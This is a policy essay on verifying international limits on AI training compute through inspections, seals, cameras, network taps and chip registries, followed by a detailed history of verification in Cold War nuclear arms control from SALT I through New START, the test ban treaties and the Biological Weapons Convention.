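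Amodo is one of two groups trying out parts of this on real machines. It is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for verifying a model's outputs despite small differences between runs. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

Lucid Computing, a startup, has equipped racks of H100 servers in a research cluster as a testbed. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the mechanisms, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative findings. The field needs this kind of test most, but success on a few racks would not show whether the mechanisms work at scale.

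### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Inspection needs the least new technology. International inspectors would visit a data center, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras to confirm that no chips leave. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately, and Ansari agrees that there are no technical obstacles. Inspection is also the only method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as both established and highly effective. Its drawbacks are that it takes a lot of labor, each visit shows only the conditions at that time, and the host has to let the inspectors in.

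A determined owner can also fake what inspectors see. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they set out non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs, and note that a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip is stronger evidence than a serial number. Inspections therefore work better when the chips support such checks.

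Cameras can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. The IAEA uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq watched missile-engine test stands by remote-controlled camera. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of remote video as only medium, partly because AI can now generate a convincing fake live feed. They recommend video streams that the auditor controls and cameras that film each other. IAEA-grade cameras are not sold commercially, so a treaty body would have to arrange a supply.

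Ansari argues that seals and enclosures need not stop every attack as long as an attack leaves evidence. He reasons that a state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but that doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. He worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

Cameras and seals do not show what a running chip is computing. To address this, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch off the chips where verification leaves doubt, and that inspectors confirm they stay off.

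*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews and whistleblower programs among the verification methods that need little preparation. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

### Outsiders already inside AI companies

A form of inspection has already begun at American companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began hosting staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, under the kind of embedded access that Amodei proposes for the whole industry. OpenAI brought in embedded assessors in November. Both arrangements limit what the outsiders may see and publish.

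Outside evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether researchers follow their own safety rules. Hosting them also gives companies practice in admitting outsiders without losing secrets, which any treaty would require. But the evaluators are there because the company agreed. A Chinese official reading their reports would have to trust an American company and its American evaluators, and would want to know what the limits on publication had kept out. Inspectors under a treaty would need a right of entry that the host could not withdraw, and freedom to tell their own governments everything relevant.

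Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits. Voluntary access falls far short of the top level, which includes short-notice visits, hardware verification, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's developers consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Why the estimates differ

Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but that doing so appears possible "within a few years" given serious effort. In their summary table they assume five years of such effort. They published in July 2025, so five years would end in mid-2030 even if the work had started at once. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing a year later, think that a regime of monitored facilities is already technically sufficient.

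Most of this gap arises because the two groups set different requirements for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten count a site as solved if inspectors can always fall back on a shutdown, and they leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Harack and colleagues want permitted work to continue in secret while outsiders verify it. They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty must cover even those uses. A complete halt is therefore much closer to being verifiable than a cap that lets ordinary business continue, although a halt requires far more of the states that sign.

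How well verification works also depends on the size of the banned training run. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Their study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, so the conclusion does not extend to a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues also expect cheats to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

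Imperfect layers can still be useful together. Suppose each of the six would catch a given violation 40% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. If they were fully independent, the three layers that rely on people would together catch it 78% of the time, and all six would catch it 95% of the time. In practice, the combined figure for the three human layers would probably be lower, since a government that silences whistleblowers will also prepare its staff for interviews.

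Shih and colleagues, the Chinese and Western group, sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say these vary in maturity. They say that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. An engineering estimate can easily miss the need for acceptance by both countries, because a device that American testers have approved may have to go through the whole process again in China.

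AI tools may shorten some of these timelines, since much of the work is software and circuit design. They would help less with replacing millions of installed chips or negotiating access to a military data center. The table sorts the methods by when states could plausibly use them against a rival government, if serious work began now. The entry for network taps is the most optimistic, because it relies on the hopes of the designers and of Harack and colleagues that the taps can be developed quickly.

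| When | Method | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with access | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Which chips are at a declared site, and whether they are off | Reveals little about what running chips compute |
| Now | Customs data and site power monitoring | Rough chip flows and the size of clusters | Cannot identify AI training reliably |
| Now, with access to staff | Interviews and whistleblower programs | Anything that insiders know | Depends on loyalty and honesty |
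| One to three years | Chip registry with random returns | Whether registered chips are where they should be | Misses unregistered chips |
| One to three years | Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a connected chip is | A state might extract the secret keys |
| One to three years | Network taps and limits on links between chips | What leaves a site, and whether its chips can join a large run | Needs testing at full scale against a determined cheat |
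| Unknown | Recomputation and full accounting for frontier training | Whether declared runs are accurate and complete | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Unknown | Confidential computing secure against states, across whole clusters | What code the chips ran | Physical attacks and distrust of the chipmaker |
| Unknown; five and a half to eight years from a firm's start | On-chip meters and usage limits | How much computation each chip has done | Older chips lack them |

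## How did SALT I rely on satellites in place of inspectors?

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that limited their strategic nuclear forces without letting inspectors into either country. The agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement (1972) froze the number of launchers for those missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits satellites, rather than human presence, with ensuring compliance. That is broadly right for the weapons the two sides agreed to count, but much less accurate for the rest of their arsenals.

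### What the agreements limited

The Interim Agreement forbade both sides to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. These launchers were mainly silos, concrete shafts in the ground. The agreement does not state how many each side had. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history. The figure usually given for the Soviet Union, 1,618 launchers, was an American estimate that included about 90 silos still under construction, according to *SALT Compliance*, a Defense Department paper circulated by the White House aide James Connor (1976). The United States therefore relied on its own intelligence both to estimate the Soviet baseline and to check it.

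| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers (totals not in the text) | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| ABM launchers at each permitted site | 100 | 100 |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an equal number of older launchers on land or at sea. The combined land and sea totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet launchers.

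The United States could accept the smaller total partly because it led in warheads and long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. It had also added no strategic missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year. At that rate, the Soviet force would have grown by another 1,000 ICBMs over the agreement's five years.

The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. The United States had originally planned twelve complexes. Each side could leave either agreement on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

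### Why the United States gave up on inspectors

American negotiators asked for some form of on-site inspection in all their arms control talks with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970. The Soviets usually answered that inspection was an excuse for espionage. Robert Perry (1977), an analyst at the US research institute RAND, follows this deadlock in *The Faces of Verification* through talks on nuclear tests, European troop cuts and weapons in space. He quotes the writer John Newhouse, who thought the Soviet aversion was genuine but added that Moscow had little to gain from visiting American sites because the United States concealed so little.

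Perry's *Breakout Warning* (1977), a top secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the government released in June 2025, describes how officials in Washington debated relying on satellites. The agency argued in 1965 that satellites alone could verify limits on missile launchers. By 1967, President Lyndon Johnson had accepted this as a basis for informal talks, although the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not yet agree. The Joint Chiefs objected in 1968 that satellites might not reveal a violation early enough for an effective response. They also feared that using satellite evidence to accuse the Soviet Union would compromise the whole collection system.

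In August 1968 the National Security Council agreed to rely on national means of verification, but it told negotiators to seek inspections where a site or a weapon's capabilities remained ambiguous from space. In 1970 the Soviet side rejected every such proposal and would discuss only a clause that let one party ask to visit a site and the other refuse.

### What the satellites could do by 1972

By the time of the signing, the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit for almost twelve years. The first successful CORONA satellite flew in August 1960 and sent its film back to Earth in a capsule. Its early pictures showed objects as small as six to eight meters across, detailed enough for analysts to count missile sites and see that Soviet claims of superiority were false. GAMBIT satellites, first launched in 1963, photographed fewer places in more detail. By 1970 analysts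 could routinely distinguish objects about 45 centimeters across.

Besides counting known silos, analysts had to be confident that there were no others. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, quotes a 1968 intelligence report stating flatly that no new ICBM complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. Analysts were willing to write that because they believed CORONA satellites would have photographed any new complexes. Perry estimates that a new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, so it hardly mattered that film took days to reach Washington.

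Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that photographic satellites were the "primary means of verification for SALT". A new satellite, HEXAGON, was meant to combine CORONA's wide coverage with GAMBIT's detail, but the Nixon administration cancelled it in spring 1969 to save money. Nixon reversed the decision after intelligence officials pointed out that the American SALT proposals depended on HEXAGON's photographs. American negotiators bargained for more than a year counting on the satellite before it first flew in June 1971, and Nixon signed after that flight.

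The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, was less confident than the negotiators. One of its officers wrote that a colleague needed to "temper the optimism" in the group working on verification. The office planned to launch four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT satellites a year. It calculated that in the worst case SALT would require six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for the HEXAGONs and $48 million for the GAMBITs. The extra HEXAGONs would search built-up areas twice every six months for mobile ABM launchers, a search that fixed silos did not require.

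Both governments still kept their satellites officially secret, even though Congress and the public had to know something about the satellites before they could trust an agreement that depended on them. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate satellite that both governments could acknowledge openly. The United States could have used that satellite's pictures as public evidence if it accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The administration turned him down. The negotiators settled on the phrase "national technical means of verification" and never publicly said what it covered.

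### The verification clauses

The two agreements use almost the same words on verification, in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement:

1. Each side shall use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
2. Neither side may interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate in that manner.
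3. Neither side may use deliberate concealment that impedes verification of the agreement. Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices may continue.

The Soviet delegation supplied the phrase about international law, and its negotiators explained informally that national means did not include espionage, giving the U-2 spy plane as an example. By 1970, GAMBIT satellites were taking pictures about as sharp as those from the U-2 that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. If Moscow objected to the detail in the photographs and not to the airplane, it could later have called the satellites espionage too. American negotiators chose not to ask, but they did consider a statement for the record that current practices were legal. In February 1972 the Soviet delegation indicated that it would answer that the treaty text was enough, and Washington's agencies then disagreed about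 the statement.

The ban on concealment was narrow. A shipyard that had always covered its submarines could continue to do so. The ban also applied only to concealment that impeded verification of each agreement's own provisions, so either side could hide a weapon that the agreements did not mention.

The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance, exchange information and work out procedures for dismantling weapons. The commission could discuss complaints but not rule on them. It had completed fifteen sessions when Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim thought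 this had made the exchanges more candid, although he conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

### Limits that fitted the cameras

A silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build. The Interim Agreement capped silos and other launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile or the missile's accuracy.

SALT I's most important omission was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Perry writes that the United States refused to include MIRVs because national means could not verify compliance. From above, a silo looks much the same whether its missile carries one warhead or several.

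A ban on testing MIRVs looked easier to monitor, because a test releases several objects in space. But American reconnaissance satellites also released several objects. GAMBIT and CORONA each carried two film capsules at the time, and HEXAGON would carry four. The NRO tried to define a ban that would cover warheads but not film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen compared their release times, weights, propulsion and atmospheric drag, and reported that none was distinctive enough. Verification was probably not the only obstacle. The United States was well ahead in MIRVs, so leaving them out of the agreement also preserved an American advantage, and it is hard to say how much each reason counted.

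The number of warheads could therefore grow under the freeze. A side that went from one warhead to three on each of 500 missiles would add 1,000 warheads without building a new silo. The United States was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles when it signed, and the State Department history attributes the US lead in warheads to them. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, predicted critics would complain that the agreements had done nothing to reduce future offensive threats. The worry was reasonable. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Soviet missiles under the SALT I limits gained MIRVs and better accuracy until they became a real threat to Minuteman, the main American ICBM.

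The negotiators also failed to agree on mobile ICBMs. The American delegation dropped its proposal for a ban and announced that it would regard any deployment during the five years as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement restricted missile size only indirectly. Neither side could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, but they never agreed on what a heavy missile was. They did agree to increase silo dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent. That limit was looser than it appears, because a silo 15 percent larger in every dimension would have about 52 percent more volume.

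Some rules in the ABM Treaty also could not be verified by counting alone. Article VI forbade the parties to give air defense missiles or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". Satellites could find a new ABM site fairly easily, but a disguised upgrade to an existing air defense system was much harder to detect. Allen, by then a general, warned that such a program would be concealed by definition.

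### Verification and warning

William Harris's *Breakout*, a companion RAND study drafted around 1976 and also released in 2025, separates verification from warning. Warning concerns whether the strategic balance is becoming dangerous, which can happen even if both sides comply fully. "Breakout warning" covers preparations for a rapid build-up that would upset the balance, whether the agreement is still in force or has collapsed.

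Harris thought that negotiators were tempted to limit what they could verify, even when other things mattered more for stability, such as advances in missile defense, better methods of hunting submarines and more accurate or maneuverable warheads. The clauses on interference and concealment protected the gathering of evidence only about the items that SALT I limited, which Harris concluded were a "declining share" of what affected strategic stability. If he was right, the United States could verify SALT I every year and still know less and less about the danger it faced.

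Perry was concerned with how long the satellites would remain adequate. He found three assumptions behind the American position: satellites could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough to gain a serious advantage, and it would not try as long as it believed the first two. Deterrence therefore depended on what Soviet leaders believed about American cameras. Perry thought the Soviet leaders had underestimated the cameras in 1972 but understood them well by late 1976.

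Perry also worried about gaps in coverage. The United States had never designed a reconnaissance satellite specifically for treaty verification. It was replacing cheap, short-lived satellites with a few expensive ones, and its only backup was a small reserve. If a satellite failed and nobody could tell whether the Soviet Union had caused the failure, Washington would lose its evidence and have no clear reason to respond. Perry thought the weapons to fear were those that a state could prepare in secret and then deploy within nine months. He wrote that negotiators would probably have to ask for on-site inspection again if satellites became inadequate.

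Both men's job was to imagine how the Soviets might evade the agreements, and neither study went through RAND's usual peer review. Perry accepted that a breakout attempt might seem unlikely. Neither man argued that satellites had failed to count the launchers the agreements covered.

### The compliance disputes

The first serious dispute began in early 1973, when the Soviet Union started building new silos, which would violate the freeze if they were for ICBMs. The United States noticed quickly, and Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev that June. The Soviet government replied that the silos would hold launch control facilities. American analysts had already suspected this but could not confirm it. As more silos appeared in 1974 and more intelligence came in, they concluded that the explanation was probably true. The remaining concern was that the Soviet Union might later convert the silos,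 perhaps 150 of them, to launch missiles. The issue was still open in January 1976, because the Soviet Union would not make a visible design change that would rule out conversion.

A second American complaint concerned the SS-19, a new and plainly visible missile with about 50 percent more volume than the SS-11, the earlier light missile. Better cameras would not have settled this dispute, because it was about what the agreement limited. At the signing, the American delegation had declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light ICBM as heavy. The Soviet delegation had made its disagreement clear at the time, and now answered that the agreement limited launchers and not missiles. In its paper, the Defense Department acknowledged that there was no violation. When asked in the Senate about Soviet missile changes, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger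 said of the American statement that he was "not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

The radar for the SA-5, a Soviet air defense missile, was a harder case. In 1973, American sensors detected a signal similar to the radar's during Soviet ballistic missile tests, and by early 1975 the United States was reasonably confident that the radar was tracking the missiles. The Soviet side replied that it was using the radar as a test instrument, which the treaty allowed. This defense had some basis, since *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the notes attached to the treaty, records that the American delegation had exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon after the United States complained, and the United States closed the matter in April 1975 without learning for certain what the radar had been doing.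 In December it raised concerns about another radar, on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The site was missing from a list of Soviet ABM test ranges that the United States had offered in 1972 and the Soviet side had never confirmed.

Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974, and the United States complained about covers over submarine hulls and equipment at missile test ranges. The Soviet side replied that none of this violated the agreements and that American shipyards used covers too. The Defense Department acknowledged that the concealment had not hindered verification of any specific provision, and by April 1975 it had decided that the practice was no longer spreading. Perry, considering the risk of breakout, took the growth of concealment in these years as a sign that Soviet officials had learned what American satellites could see.

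Moscow's complaints were similar. It objected to shelters that the United States had placed over Minuteman silos during construction. Washington said they protected fresh concrete and welding from the weather, but Moscow said they blocked its view and should be removed immediately. Moscow also raised the issue of 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, all out of service since 1966 and most no longer owned by the US government. Under procedures agreed in 1974, reactivating a dismantled launcher had to take about as long as building a new one.

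Satellites worked best for counting. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group* examined 67 older Soviet ICBM launchers that should have been completely dismantled or destroyed by early October 1976. It judged at least 39 fully dismantled. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment and parts remained at the sites. The other eight were further behind.

Americans disagreed about what the record meant. According to a treaty history reproduced in Russian Life (2008), in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information allayed the concern. Both governments declared in 1977 that the ABM Treaty had operated effectively. The Senate Intelligence Committee valued the commission but expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in the next agreement, SALT II, as far as it could. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and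 the Problems of Verification* was more critical. It warned that legalistic defenses could be self-defeating if officials ignored the political context, and it saw the ambiguities as serving Soviet plans for new weapons.

The record of known disputes also cannot show how much the satellites missed, and no commission could have determined it. Harris quotes Amrom Katz, an arms control official, who observed that American intelligence had never found anything the Soviet Union had successfully hidden. The uncertainty was probably small for silos, since hiding hundreds of large construction projects for years would have been very difficult. It was greater for mobile missiles and for weapons still in development.

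SALT I is therefore a good precedent for signing without inspectors, but not for signing without verification. The United States dropped its demand for inspectors' access after it found that satellites worked, and then accepted limits narrow enough for satellites to check. An AI agreement on the same model would have to limit something that intelligence services can already find and count.

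## When states signed first, did verification catch up?

The case for starting with partly verifiable limits assumes that verification will improve once an agreement exists. In nuclear arms control it often did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones, and recommends building an initial, incomplete system for AI with gaps that governments can close quickly if the political will arises. But almost any strong system has a weaker predecessor, so the sequence alone doesn't show that signing early caused the improvement. A fair test must also include a treaty whose verification never improved.

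### Strategic arms: from satellites to inspectors

SALT I had committed both sides to keep negotiating, so the SALT II talks began in November 1972 and produced a treaty in June 1979. The treaty capped each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. It set a lower cap of 1,320 on missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that satellites could not count.

The negotiators got around this problem with a counting rule. Under SALT II's agreed statements, once a side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. A side that had 200 silos of one type and put MIRVs in only 120 of them would still use up 200 of its allowed 1,320. The rule could overstate the number of MIRVed missiles, but satellites could check the count.

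The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes two other additions. Similar weapons that fell under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, had to differ in ways satellites could see. The two governments also exchanged simple lists of their weapons, and none of these improvements depended on better cameras.

The rule on telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, was less successful. SALT II banned encryption that would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification required, so the side doing the testing decided what to encrypt. When President Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, he cited encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Negotiators do seem to have learned from this badly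 written rule. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) banned encryption with few exceptions and required both sides to exchange tapes of the data.

The United States never ratified SALT II. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and both governments then observed the limits informally. Critics had already objected to promises that a later treaty would repair an earlier one. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), Nixon's officials had hoped in 1972 that follow-on talks would reduce the Soviet threat to American missile silos. The Soviet Union refused to cut its heavy missiles, and the United States eventually dropped the demand. SALT II was easier to verify than SALT I, but it did not remove the threat to the silos,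 which had most worried its American critics.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 brought in inspectors to verify the elimination of all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They checked each side's initial declarations, watched the destruction of missiles and could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to an inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because finding even one missile after the deadline would prove a violation.

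START extended inspections to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and required detailed data on their numbers and locations. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than declared.

After that, progress was uneven. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions and did not define the warheads it limited, so each side chose the number it declared. New START, signed in 2010, restored definitions and direct warhead counts, with up to 18 inspections a year. It was simpler than the first START, partly because the United States had spent 15 years counting Russian missiles and worried less about hidden ones. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticized the treaty for dropping important START provisions on inspections, telemetry and production monitoring. Both views have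 some merit, because knowledge gained under one treaty can reduce the checking that the next one needs, but it becomes less useful as forces change.

### What the treaties contributed, and what Gorbachev did

The early treaties mainly gave later negotiators definitions and institutions. START reused parts of SALT II and made the vague parts more precise. SALT I's ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means reappeared in START and New START, where it also covered concealment at test ranges.

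The Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum for complaints under SALT I, also had successors. Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator of New START, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that all US nuclear arms control treaties have had such a commission. The INF Treaty's commission spent much of its first 18 months on disputes about monitoring at the Votkinsk and Magna factories. Without a forum, such practical disputes could easily have become accusations of cheating.

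On-site inspection owed much more to political change. Moscow was still resisting it when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, 13 years after SALT I. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, his negotiators accepted mandatory inspections of military exercises. These replaced voluntary measures from 1975, and the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described compliance with those earlier measures as "spotty to non-existent". *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) traces the concession to Soviet diplomacy after Gorbachev took office. The INF Treaty followed 15 months after the Stockholm agreement.

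Better technology does not explain the change. Baker notes that the inspections mostly involved simple measurement, which inspectors could have done in 1972. The SALT agreements probably saved time once Moscow was willing to admit inspectors, because negotiators already had definitions and a forum to build on, but there is little sign that they made Moscow willing. The order of the later steps may have mattered more. Soviet officials admitted foreigners first to exercises, then to intermediate-range missile sites and finally to long-range missile bases, so each step set a precedent for a more sensitive one.

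### How New START's monitoring ended

Most of New START's monitoring had stopped long before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. NTI's *The End of New START* describes how it stopped. The two countries agreed to suspend inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications.

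The United States therefore had to check a detailed treaty largely with its own intelligence for almost three years. According to its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads all year, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department said inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, and it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. This is a fairly encouraging result for a state considering a partly verifiable limit, although American analysts were drawing on years of earlier inspections.

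CSIS's *A New Era* points out that when the treaty expired, the two countries lost its legal caps and its ban on interfering with national technical means. Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center, had warned of this in 2010, during the Senate debate on New START. When opponents said the treaty's verification was too weak, he replied that shelving it would not improve verification, because the United States would have no inspections and weaker legal protection for its monitoring satellites. Each treaty's ban on interference protects only the monitoring of that treaty, so it ends when the treaty ends.

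Krepon counted three other treaties in force with such a clause. The United States has since left the INF Treaty, and Russia has left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That appears to leave only a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests, which either side can end at five-year intervals. His argument is legally sound, but its practical importance is harder to judge. The satellites still work, and both countries have other reasons not to attack them. The clause also did not stop Russia from developing a satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon, which American intelligence reported while New START was still in force.

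Russia had offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification, and the United States never formally replied. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Negotiations on a new agreement had not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

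### Nuclear tests: leave out what nobody can check

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Tests in the atmosphere released radioactive debris that other countries could collect. Underground tests produced tremors, and seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors were supposed to visit the sites of ambiguous tremors, but by early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

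Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 tremors a year were doubtful and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. If ten were secret tests, three inspections would find at least one 50% of the time and seven would do so 81% of the time. Neither three nor seven inspections would have given much protection against a single test, though real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

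In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where national technical means could detect them. It ended most radioactive fallout from American and Soviet testing without any inspections. But both countries kept testing underground, and roughly two thirds of all their tests came after they signed. The treaty may have delayed a complete ban, because it reduced the fallout that had been the main reason for public anger about testing.

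The next limit was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. To verify it, seismologists had to estimate an explosion's size from the tremor, but the same explosion produces a stronger tremor in some kinds of rock than in others. In a typical formula, magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude and analysts don't correct for it, a 100-kiloton test looks like one of about 250 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s, but many seismologists thought the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic signals better than the Nevada site.

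The treaty called for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have helped settle the question. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the United States was reluctant to ratify because it doubted it could verify the limit. Both countries observed the limit informally in the meantime.

They broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. American scientists used a cable buried near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. Both sides also recorded the tremors, so they could calibrate their seismic estimates against a direct measurement. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules, including on-site measurement of larger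 tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signing.

By contrast, scientists began preparing to verify a complete test ban long before states signed one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both Cold War blocs, to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. The group ran its first large trial in 1984 and a second in 1991, then started a third in 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). When the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, the group had been designing and testing the system for two decades.

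The CTBT has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its signatories have nevertheless built most of the monitoring network, which Baker puts at about 300 stations. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but inspectors cannot investigate a suspected test until the treaty enters into force. In the New Paradigms Forum's *On Nuclear Testing and Outer Space Security*, a former US official writes that Russia and China have apparently conducted secret tests too small for the sensors to detect. If so, even the CTBT's ban is only partly verifiable.

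Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this history. In 1963, governments limited what they could monitor, which supports starting early. But scientists spent 20 years developing the system for a complete ban before any government signed one, which supports building the technology first. Setting limits and building the technology went on together, and the group in Geneva began its work before governments had agreed on a complete ban.

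### Biological weapons: a ban without a regime

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspectors or routine declarations. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. Governments accepted these weak provisions partly because many officials thought the weapons had little military value, and the United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

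Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify because whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same strain and equipment could serve a weapons program. Counting stocks helps little, since a small sample can grow into a large quantity within days. A weapons laboratory may also look like any other in satellite images.

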